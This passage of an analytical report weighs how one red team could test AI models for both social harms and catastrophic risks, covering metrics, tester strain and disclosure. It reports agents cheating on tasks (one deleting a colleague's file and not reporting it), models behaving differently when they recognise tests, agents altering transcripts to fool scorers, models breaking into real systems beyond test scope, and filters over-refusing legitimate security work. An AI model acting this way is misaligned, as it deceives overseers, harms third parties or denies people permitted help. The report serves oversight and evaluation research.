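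*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. A language model scored how directly each paper addressed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, meaning they scored low on both. The other field didn't come up at all in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers.

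"Disengaged" is a harsh label for many of these papers, because a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field, even if its author knows it well. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figures aren't a fully independent check.

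None of the 59 papers that engaged closely with both fields dealt with robustness against attacks, a subject that 20% of the disengaged papers covered. For a red team, this is the more worrying result. The people who write across both fields mostly write about values and governance. They might be good at deciding what a combined team should test, but a manager would still have to find people who can break a model.

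Neither study measures the supply of testers directly. Co-authorship shows who has worked together, but a company can hire a fairness researcher and a security engineer who have never met. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship misses other ways of exchanging ideas, and their data exclude industry reports and preprints. Many good testers don't publish at all, including hackers, nurses and speakers of languages that few researchers know. Closer ties between the fields also wouldn't supply virologists or child-protection officers, since both fields consist mainly of people who study AI. The two studies are stronger evidence that members of a combined team will start with different vocabularies and priorities than that such a team would be impossible to recruit.

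### The strain of the work

A tester may have to write like a racist for an afternoon to find out whether a model will write racist propaganda. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this active role makes red teaming different from content moderation, in which people review material others have posted. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated person. Participants showed physical signs of stress even when that person appeared only as text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

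Some red-teamers have reported nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is guilt or shame from acting against one's own values. Gillespie and colleagues point out that there is little direct research on how common this is, so much of the argument relies on evidence about content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used clinical interviews to compare moderators in the United States with people in technical support and data labelling. It found signs of higher risk for some moderators but did not establish that the job caused their problems. Applying these findings to red-teamers is plausible, but it relies on an analogy between the two jobs.

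The South Korean study did measure the effects on testers directly. After 45 minutes of drawing out insults about their own group, their distress and negative feelings had risen sharply. They also thought others valued their group less, though their opinion of themselves did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the insults and how much from doing a tiring task. The researchers had also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and an employer that skipped this screening might see worse results.

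Some of the effects were good. Many testers felt that they were protecting others, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. But the study shows a trade-off in social-harm testing, because the people best placed to recognise an insult are often the people it hurts most.

Support schemes may help less than employers hope. Pendse and colleagues describe research which found that content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This doesn't prove that the services fail, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help. Some people also avoid counselling because they fear that the counsellor will report to their employer. Gillespie and colleagues therefore criticise organisers who treat an event as safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Pendse and colleagues recommend paid peer support.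 They also suggest that testers deliberately step out of their role, as actors do, for example by using a separate computer account for hostile conversations.

Automation could make the remaining human work worse. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how people who label and test data receive more of the complex and disturbing material as software takes over routine tasks. If a red team automates its simple tests for slurs, its staff may have fewer conversations to review, but those conversations may be more disturbing on average.

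A red team with a combined mandate could rotate testers between disturbing and less disturbing work. This might protect them from upsetting material, but none of these studies tested whether it does. Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments based on advice for social workers, whose managers can reduce fatigue by giving them a mixture of cases. That advice was mainly about repetitive work and the feeling of having little effect.

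Rotation would reduce each person's exposure without reducing the total. If ten testers each spend 40 hours a week on abuse, the company could instead have 20 people spend 20 hours each on it and the rest of their time on malware. This helps if the second 20 hours do more harm than the first. If a short exposure does most of the harm, rotation spreads it to more people. The South Korean results after only 45 minutes make that a real possibility.

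Rotation also works only for people whose skills carry over. A generalist who writes jailbreaks can move from harassment to malware for a month, though they may be somewhat slower at first. Most of the South Korean testers struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. But the only Vietnamese speaker on a team can't swap jobs with its virologist, so the specialists who judge the worst material would get the least relief. A company would have to hire a second person with the same expertise or give these specialists fewer hours of testing.

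## Can the same measures serve both kinds of risk?

The same measures can only partly serve both kinds of risk. A team can calculate an attack success rate for slurs and another for weapons instructions, but the two percentages describe different events, and neither measures how much damage the failures would do. Each kind of risk also needs some measures that make little sense for the other.

### Harms that appear only in a pattern

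Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias by looking for patterns across 50 pictures per prompt. The generator would fail if it drew nearly every secretary as a woman and nearly every boss as a man. A single picture of a female secretary with a male boss would not count as a failure, since many real offices look like that.

Bullwinkel and colleagues print sample images but no totals, so suppose that 40 of the 50 pictures show a female secretary. The generator's true rate could then plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. That range rules out an even split, but whether the generator is biased depends on the standard chosen. It shows too many women if the standard is an even split, but too few if the standard is the actual United States workforce, where women hold about nine in ten secretarial jobs.

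Other tests for social harms compare groups, for example by swapping the name on a job application. Still others rely on human ratings, and raters may disagree for good reasons. In Google DeepMind's STAR study, people from the group under attack reported more hate speech than outsiders did. Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide this difference, so a team does better to report them separately.

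Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons why social harms are hard to measure. After a tester gets one harmful reply, the team doesn't know how often that prompt or similar ones would produce another. It also has little idea why the prompt worked. And people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful, unless a detailed policy settles it. An ordinary security flaw is usually easier to reproduce, explain and grade. The first two reasons apply to weapons questions as well, because a jailbreak can also work unpredictably and for no known reason. Only the third clearly separates the two kinds of risk, since hardly anyone disputes that a working recipe for nerve gas is harmful.

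The user's intent matters too. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish a hostile user, who tries to get harmful content, from an ordinary user who triggers it by accident. They consider the accident probably worse, even if the content is identical, and say that most research overlooks it. An attack success rate covers only the hostile user. Suppose a chatbot fails on 3% of a million hostile prompts and in 0.01% of a billion ordinary conversations. The hostile prompts produce 30,000 bad replies, mostly to people who wanted them, while ordinary users receive 100,000 bad replies they didn't ask for.

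Even a perfect count of bad replies would not measure their consequences. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call the immediate output a first-order effect and its longer-term consequences, such as changes in how people behave or work, second-order effects. They would use red teaming to identify failures and field testing, which observes regular use, to find out how far those failures extend.

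### Ability, resistance and argument

For catastrophic risks, developers usually start by testing what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes two common kinds of capability test. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer judged safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment tests for particular abilities, such as one that a weapons project would need.

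A model's refusals hardly matter unless it is able to help cause a catastrophe. If it is, the developer needs evidence that safeguards will stop a determined attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a natural measure for these risks because it reflects the attacker's persistence, but it would be an odd measure for gender bias, which ordinary users can encounter without spending anything.

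Developers then combine the results into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes early work on such arguments, which borrow from the safety cases of other industries. A safety case sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For AI, the evidence might be that a model cannot do something dangerous, that it shows no tendency to do it, or that safeguards would stop it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out how strongly a single test can support such an argument, particularly for rare events. Outsiders often can't check the whole argument, because developers redact parts of their risk reports.

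An argument from inability has little use for most social harms. Even a weak model can insult someone or invent a law.

### One model, 5.7% and 8.0%

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is close to a scorecard for a combined mandate. It has 17 benchmarks and sorts its measurements into "general risks", including bias and harmful content, and "catastrophic risks", including chemical weapons and loss of control. The table gives three scores for three models from November 2026.

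| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The first two columns give the chance that a jailbreak gets help with a weapon in one attempt. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, known as reward hacking, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

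Gemini 4 Neon's similar scores of 5.7% and 8.0% describe different situations. An attacker who wants a chemical weapon won't stop after one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 5.7% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 69% of the time. The real figure could be lower or higher, since attempts are rarely independent. The 5.7% score also doesn't measure whether the answer would have helped anyone build a weapon.

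The cheating test has no attacker. A company that ran the agent 1,000 times on similar tasks would expect about 80 runs with some cheating, and would mainly want to know how much damage they did. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario gets the same 8.0% average as one that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The second agent would be easier to manage, since the company could keep it away from those two kinds of task.

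The average of the two scores, 6.85%, is not the probability of any event. If Google halved the cheating rate to 4.0% while chemical breaks rose to 9.7%, the average would stay the same, even though the model would be easier to misuse. Gray Swan counts both scores among its catastrophic risks, so putting measures in the same risk category does not make them comparable.

Comparing scores within a column makes more sense, but small gaps may mean little. Faisal reports that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a cheating score of 4.1%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% in the table could therefore easily be due to chance.

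Even a single event can have several success rates. Gray Swan reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million messages in its November 2026 contest broke a model's safeguards. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A company worried about the volume of bad replies would want the first figure, and one worried about how many people could get past its safeguards would want the second.

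### What must match before two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions that are together sufficient for attack success rates to be comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Testers need to define what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, what access and resources the attacker has, and how many tries count as one attempt. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures those quantities accurately. Its prompts must represent the chosen goals, and its judge must recognise success correctly.

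Their main example of a failure on the first condition is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first generated 392 replies to each question and kept the most promising, while the other generated one. If each reply to a question has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

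Chouldechova and colleagues then asked a version of Llama 2 each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times, with no jailbreak and with a setting that makes replies more random. The judge counted at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition alone seems to achieve much of what a sophisticated jailbreak does.

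Many of those 160 questions were hardly harmful, which fails the second condition. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten questions about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. An 80% success rate on such questions is weak evidence about safety.

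Judges cause a less visible problem. If α is the true failure rate, T the share of real failures that the judge catches, and F the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then on average:

reported rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, two models each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more failures on the second.

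False alarms distort the reported failure rate much more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If the true failure rate is 20%, the reported rate is 18.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 0.1%, the reported rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate. About 11 of every 12 flagged replies are then harmless. A judge that works well for frequent insults may therefore be useless for rare weapons failures, even if it is equally accurate on both.

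Published headlines rarely give enough detail to check these conditions. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports success rates of up to 88% in July from attacks of up to five turns. Gray Swan's biological scores for the three models above range from 2.9% to 6.2%. The tests differed in their models, attacks, number of tries and instructions to testers, all of which can change success rates, so the lower scores don't by themselves show rapid progress.

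Tests for cheating have the same problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cyber tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. That doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low scores, because a model can cheat in fewer than one in a hundred ordinary runs and still count as having cheated.

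A slur rate and a weapons rate fail the first condition for comparison because their goals and definitions of success differ. The team can still compare each rate with its own earlier value if it uses the same prompts, number of tries and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. A single set of working weapons instructions is worth reporting whatever the rate.

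### An uplift trial with nine successes

Uplift trials avoid some of these problems because they measure what people manage to do. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 153 novices attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025. The organisers decided in advance that their main question would be how many people in each group completed the core sequence of tasks.

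The completion rate was 5.2% in the AI group (four people) and 6.6% in the internet group (five people). People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

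The main result does not prove that AI gave no help, because a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Newer models may also help more than those tested. The participants were novices, so the trial provides no direct evidence about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

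The randomised trial is probably the easiest catastrophic-risk measure to adapt for social harms. Researchers could assign some lonely people to use a companion chatbot for eight weeks and others not to, then compare their wellbeing. This would capture the second-order effects that Schwartz and colleagues say benchmarks miss. It would not produce a common score for both kinds of risk, because changes in loneliness and laboratory success have no shared scale. It would also be unethical to assign people at risk of suicide to a chatbot that the researchers expected to harm them.

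### When the model recognises the test

All of these measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, and some models don't. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of test runs as tests, and cheats in 0.5% of those and in 10% of the runs it takes to be real. The measured rate is then about 1.5%, although users would see nearly 10%. More test runs would make the measured rate more precise without correcting the error. The 3/n bound on the failure rate likewise applies only to behaviour under test conditions.

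Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how training could produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a reward for completing a task and incurs a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle. Extra safety training may not help if the agent can distinguish it from task training, because the agent can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. Baum analyses the incentives but does not measure how often this happens.

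Agents can also act on false beliefs about how they are being scored. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they worked on ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed a scorer would check them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A model's ability to recognize tests matters most when testing for misalignment, because the main question is what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. It also matters for capability tests, because a model could deliberately do badly and appear to fall below a capability threshold. It is less of a problem in uplift trials, because a novice asking for help with a cell culture looks much like any other student.

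Most social harms are easier to test without the model detecting the test. Testers can replay real conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, and a question about a headache contains few clues that it is a test. Artificial bias tests are an exception. A model given two identical job applications under different names may well detect the purpose, so an even-handed answer would be weak evidence of how it treats applicants one at a time.

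### When a safer score means a worse answer

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless to a nurse who needs to know a safe dose or an engineer repairing a security flaw. Refusing legitimate requests is called over-refusal, and attack success rates don't measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safety, and that other researchers increasingly question that assumption.

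Anthropic deliberately accepts some over-refusal. For its Claude Fable 5 model, it set the filters on cybersecurity requests to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin", and made the margin wider than for earlier models. The filters still block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. Anthropic also expects to block penetration testing and red teaming, which defenders rely on, until it can better limit them to people it trusts.

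Small changes to a filter can affect many people because legitimate requests greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a filter receives a million security requests, 1,000 of them harmful. It stops 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. A stricter setting stops 99.9% but wrongly blocks 5%. The change stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 30,000 more legitimate ones. The stricter setting may be better if one of the nine would have shut down a hospital, and worse if all nine would have done little harm. The attack success rate and the number of refusals can't settle this because they don't measure how much harm each request would have caused.

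Biology and chemistry involve the same conflict. In *Introducing DualChem*, Sehwag (2026) describes a benchmark for chemistry questions where the same answer could support either legitimate research or an attack, and says safeguards must be balanced against beneficial uses. In an article on the Cisco tests, Constantin reports that the CDC, the US public health agency, "was also blocked". If the filters were responsible, they stopped a legitimate user while letting Cisco's testers through.

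Stricter refusals can also create social harms. Someone in distress who asks which medicines are dangerous together may need a careful answer, and a blunt refusal could end the conversation. Refusals may also affect some groups more than others, for example if a filter mistakes slang or a regional dialect for a threat. A combined team has an advantage over separate ones here, provided it runs both sets of prompts on the same version of the model. It could then see, for example, that a new filter had halved failures on weapons prompts but doubled refusals to worried patients, before the model was released.

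### Severity scales and separate reports

A severity scale could correct one obvious fault of success rates, which is that they count every success equally. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
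- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The combined scores give a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores 0 on the first question scores 0 overall. The score therefore depends on the date as well as the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before any other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

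The team can't simply extend this scale to social harms. Anyone can already write a racial slur, so a jailbreak that produces slurs adds nothing to an attacker's abilities and would always score 0. A dangerous reply to a suicidal user would also score 0, because there is no attacker. A scale for social harms would have to start with what happens to the victim, as Microsoft's draft guidelines on distressed users do. The team would then have two scales, and no reason to think a 3 on one was as bad as a 3 on the other.

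Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, argue that existing biology benchmarks measure knowledge and uplift reliably, but that developers also need measures that put real-world risks in context. Expected harm could put social and catastrophic risks on one scale, but the probability of a catastrophe is mostly guesswork. Suppose a team estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths, but if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the toll is anywhere from 1 to 100. A social harm that kills 40 people a year could then rank above or below it, and a biased hiring tool would count for very little because it may kill nobody.

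Reporting the two kinds of risk separately avoids this false precision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, has one grade for "Current Harms" and another for "Existential Safety". It describes existential safety as the weakest area across the industry, with no company above a C-, and a single grade could have hidden that. But because both grades are letters, readers may still treat a D in one as equal to a D in the other. A red team can avoid this by keeping each result in its own unit, such as breaks per attempt, dollars per jailbreak or the difference in scores between two groups of applicants.

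When engineers have time for only one repair before launch, the manager still has to choose between those results by deciding how much worse one failure is than another. Setting L to divide testing hours requires the same judgement. If the results are reported separately, other people can see that the manager made this judgement and argue with it. Averaging the results builds the judgement into the score, usually by giving every percentage the same weight.

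## Do the rules for publishing findings conflict?

The rules for publishing findings do conflict, but mostly over particular details and less over the two kinds of risk. Researchers who test for social harms usually want to publish prompts, replies and failure rates, while those who test for weapons risks usually withhold anything that could help an attacker. A team covering both can follow both practices if it decides whether to publish each detail based on what a reader could do with it. Sorting whole findings by risk category, or applying one rule to everything, causes problems.

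### Why publish?

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot treats job applicants of every caste alike. Indian job-seekers can check this claim only if they know which prompts the testers used and what counted as a failure. They might notice that every surname in the test came from one region, a mistake the company's own staff could easily miss.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. Singh and colleagues ask whose interests red teaming protects and who gets to define problematic behaviour. A company that keeps its findings private decides both alone. They also point out that public events let people evaluate only systems that companies have already built. People who had no say in the design can still object to the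 results if they see them.

Other researchers need the method as well as the results. Feffer and colleagues, who studied red-teaming instructions, argue that nobody can interpret results without the instructions that produced them. They ask teams to describe at least 13 features of an exercise, including the testers' expertise, the scoring rules and the time allowed. In the work they reviewed, that time ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

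Publication also lets outsiders hold developers to account. NIST had not published the findings of its 2024 exercise by August 2025, so customers could not use them to ask what the developers had fixed.

Publishing findings has drawbacks even for social harms. A developer can train its model to pass the published prompts without improving its replies to similar ones, so testers have reason to keep some prompts unpublished. Published transcripts can also identify testers who drew on their own experience of discrimination.

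### Why withhold?

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. A red team creates one if it gets a chatbot to correct a flawed method for making a nerve agent. If a paper that prints the corrected method has 50,000 readers, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, there is about a 5% chance that at least one does. Nobody can take the method back once it is published, and the other readers gain little from it, because a one-sentence summary would tell them that the model is unsafe.

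A jailbreak and the answer it produces are separate hazards. If a developer hosts the model itself, it may be able to block the jailbreak quickly, making the jailbreak much less useful. But if the answer contains a working laboratory method, that method will still help an attacker in ten years. A jailbreak for an open-weight model also stays useful, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

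Withholding a finding makes less sense when the information is already easy to get. But a tester who checks each sentence of an answer against a textbook may underestimate the risk of the whole answer, because a model can select and arrange public facts in a way that saves an attacker months of work.

Secrecy has a security cost too. Developers can't block a jailbreak they have never heard of, and academic researchers can't study why it worked.

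### Telling the developer first

Computer security researchers have argued over this choice for decades, and many now follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which confirms it and prepares a fix. The researcher publishes when the fix is out or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could postpone publication indefinitely and would have little reason to finish the fix quickly.

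*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI. Researchers would submit standard flaw reports and follow rules of engagement, and developers would run disclosure programmes that protect researchers who follow the rules from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass reports to everyone affected, because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. The flaw reports from DEF CON in 2024 suggest that outsiders can use such reports to document ordinary failures as well as jailbreaks.

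Security disclosure rules don't fully fit AI flaws. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, whereas retraining a model may only make a failure rarer. The researcher and the developer need to agree on what counts as a repair, or they could reach the disclosure deadline disagreeing about whether the flaw has been fixed.

Waiting is also harder to defend when there is no attacker. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people a day false advice about a medicine, and a fifth of them would ignore it if they had seen a warning. Over a 90-day delay, 18,000 people follow advice they would otherwise have ignored. Early publication would not have helped anyone exploit the flaw, so the delay mainly protects the company's reputation. A combined team that applied the 90-day security deadline to every finding would publish this one too late, and would perhaps publish a weapons jailbreak too early if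 the developer still couldn't block it by then.

### Both rules in one paper

Feffer and colleagues followed both rules in their own experiment. They published the instruction sets they gave the attacking model, so anyone can generate new attacks from the same wording. But they withheld the raw attacks and removed the operative part of a weapons-related output that they showed as an example.

Under this compromise, another team could repeat the experiment from the instructions, but it could not check whether the automatic judge scored the original attacks correctly. Releasing only the attacks about copyright would have allowed some checking, but even those aren't obviously safe to release, because a jailbreak written to extract a novel may also extract instructions for making a poison.

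A review of earlier work found no settled practice for disclosure. Some teams released full prompts, and others withheld them to prevent misuse. Others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions, which protects nobody and makes the results hard to use.

### What Anthropic's redactions hid

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with passages removed. The report argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its section on misalignment sets out eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Outsiders could therefore follow the argument but could not see all the evidence for it.

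Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

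The missing examples seem to have changed the reviewers' reasons more than their rating. This still matters a good deal because a model's limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, while good monitoring might keep working. A reader of the public version could agree that the risk was low but expect it to stay low for longer than the full evidence supports.

Anthropic removed much more from METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some cuts were hard to describe without revealing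 what they covered.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public August report also sounded more certain than the private one. In public, Anthropic described a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

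METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Admitting this uncertainty would probably not have helped a weapons-maker or taught a rival much about training models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Faster rivals could be a safety problem if everyone then had less time for testing, but they would also threaten Anthropic's business. An outsider can't tell which reason was behind a particular cut. Both reasons differ from the usual argument about weapons, which is that an attacker might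 read the findings.

### A testing framework the public can't read

In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but withheld the whole document from the public, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #79* (2026).

Officials have reasonable grounds for keeping test questions secret. Developers could train their models on the questions, and a list of the abilities that most worry officials could give an attacker ideas. These reasons apply much less to the subjects of the tests, how officials interpret results, or what happens after a bad result. Without that information, the public can't tell whether the framework covers any social harms. If a company announced good results under the framework, its customers would learn very little, because they wouldn't know how the model had been tested.

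### Where the categories mislead

Child sexual abuse material is a social harm that needs stricter handling than most weapons questions. The restriction begins before publication, because testing whether a model can produce this material can itself be a crime, as it was under UK law in 2024. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. US federal law also makes it a crime to produce or knowingly possess such images, and in 2025 it had no general exemption for people testing AI models.

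Permission to test a model does not include permission to publish the evidence. An authorised tester could report how often the model failed, but ordinary researchers and journalists could not lawfully examine the images to verify the figure. They would have to rely on a second authorised body to check it.

A transcript in which a chatbot describes a suicide method is good evidence of a social harm, but printing it in full could endanger a reader in crisis. A red team can publish the user's messages and describe the failure while leaving out the method, much as guidelines for journalists advise.

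Developers can often publish evidence about misalignment with little risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company also explained how it searched for such cases. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found nothing else as serious. Readers can use these details to judge how thorough the search was without learning how to break into systems.

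Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It did so in nine of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its assessment alongside an independent report on the institute's website, so readers could compare the two accounts.

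A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions about the earlier incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered, including what prompts the models received, what their reasoning showed, and how close one model came to obtaining funds. Anthropic could probably answer the last question without helping an attacker. A less obvious risk of publishing complete prompts and transcripts is that later models may train on them and learn to recognise the test.

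Some findings about weapons safeguards are also safe to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes its headline figure from the public August report. The filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Because the gap had closed by August, the public could learn from the report that an important safeguard had been missing for eleven months without attackers learning where to look.

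Anthropic has published a much less detailed account of its own weapons red teaming. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks of its filters for biological weapons, and compared it with bug bounties that ran between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to match or beat the hundreds of people who take part in those bounties, and reports that it did. An attacker learns almost nothing from this account, but outsiders can't verify it without seeing the jailbreaks. That makes it weaker evidence than the admission about contractor chats, which made the company look worse.

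A combined team would do better to sort its records by what a hostile reader could do with them, roughly as in this table.

| Detail | What a hostile reader could do with it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to testers and scoring rules | Usually little | Publish |
| Failure rates and number of tries | Choose the weakest model | Publish, after warning the developer of a severe weakness |
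| A reply that contains a stereotype | Nothing new | Publish, without identifying the tester |
| A jailbreak that still works | Reuse it | Tell developers first and publish after repair |
| A correct answer about making a weapon | Follow it | Restrict permanently |
| The record of an agent's break-in | Exploit any flaw that remains open | Publish after the affected organisation has repaired it |
| Child sexual abuse images | Keep or spread illegal material | Follow the law and publish only totals and lawful descriptions |

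### One rule for everything

A team required to publish everything would eventually release a jailbreak or a laboratory method that it could not take back. To prevent this, its testers might avoid dangerous subjects or keep vague notes. There would then be less testing to examine, even though the rule was meant to make the testing more accountable.

Withholding every finding does harm that is harder to see. Suppose 95 of a team's 100 findings concern bias, false information and distressed users, and five concern weapons. Restricting all 100 to keep the weapons findings secret also keeps the other 95 from the people they affect. It could also discourage the testers that social-harm work needs most. A member of a stereotyped group may not want to spend hours collecting insults and then sign an agreement not to tell anyone what she found.

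A large company is probably more likely to publish too little than too much. Executives notice when a dangerous detail leaks, but they seldom hear complaints about a report that nobody outside knows exists. Lawyers and commercial managers often have their own reasons for caution. This reasoning is based on incentives, since no study found so far measures how combined teams decide what to publish.

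### Public summaries, restricted details and outside reviewers

Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets a summary of the methods and results. Vetted specialists get the restricted material, and outside reviewers tell the public whether the summary is fair.

In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for removing text: that it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit did not justify releasing it. An internal Stress-Testing Team and METR saw the unredacted report, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and received five passages that the public version left out.

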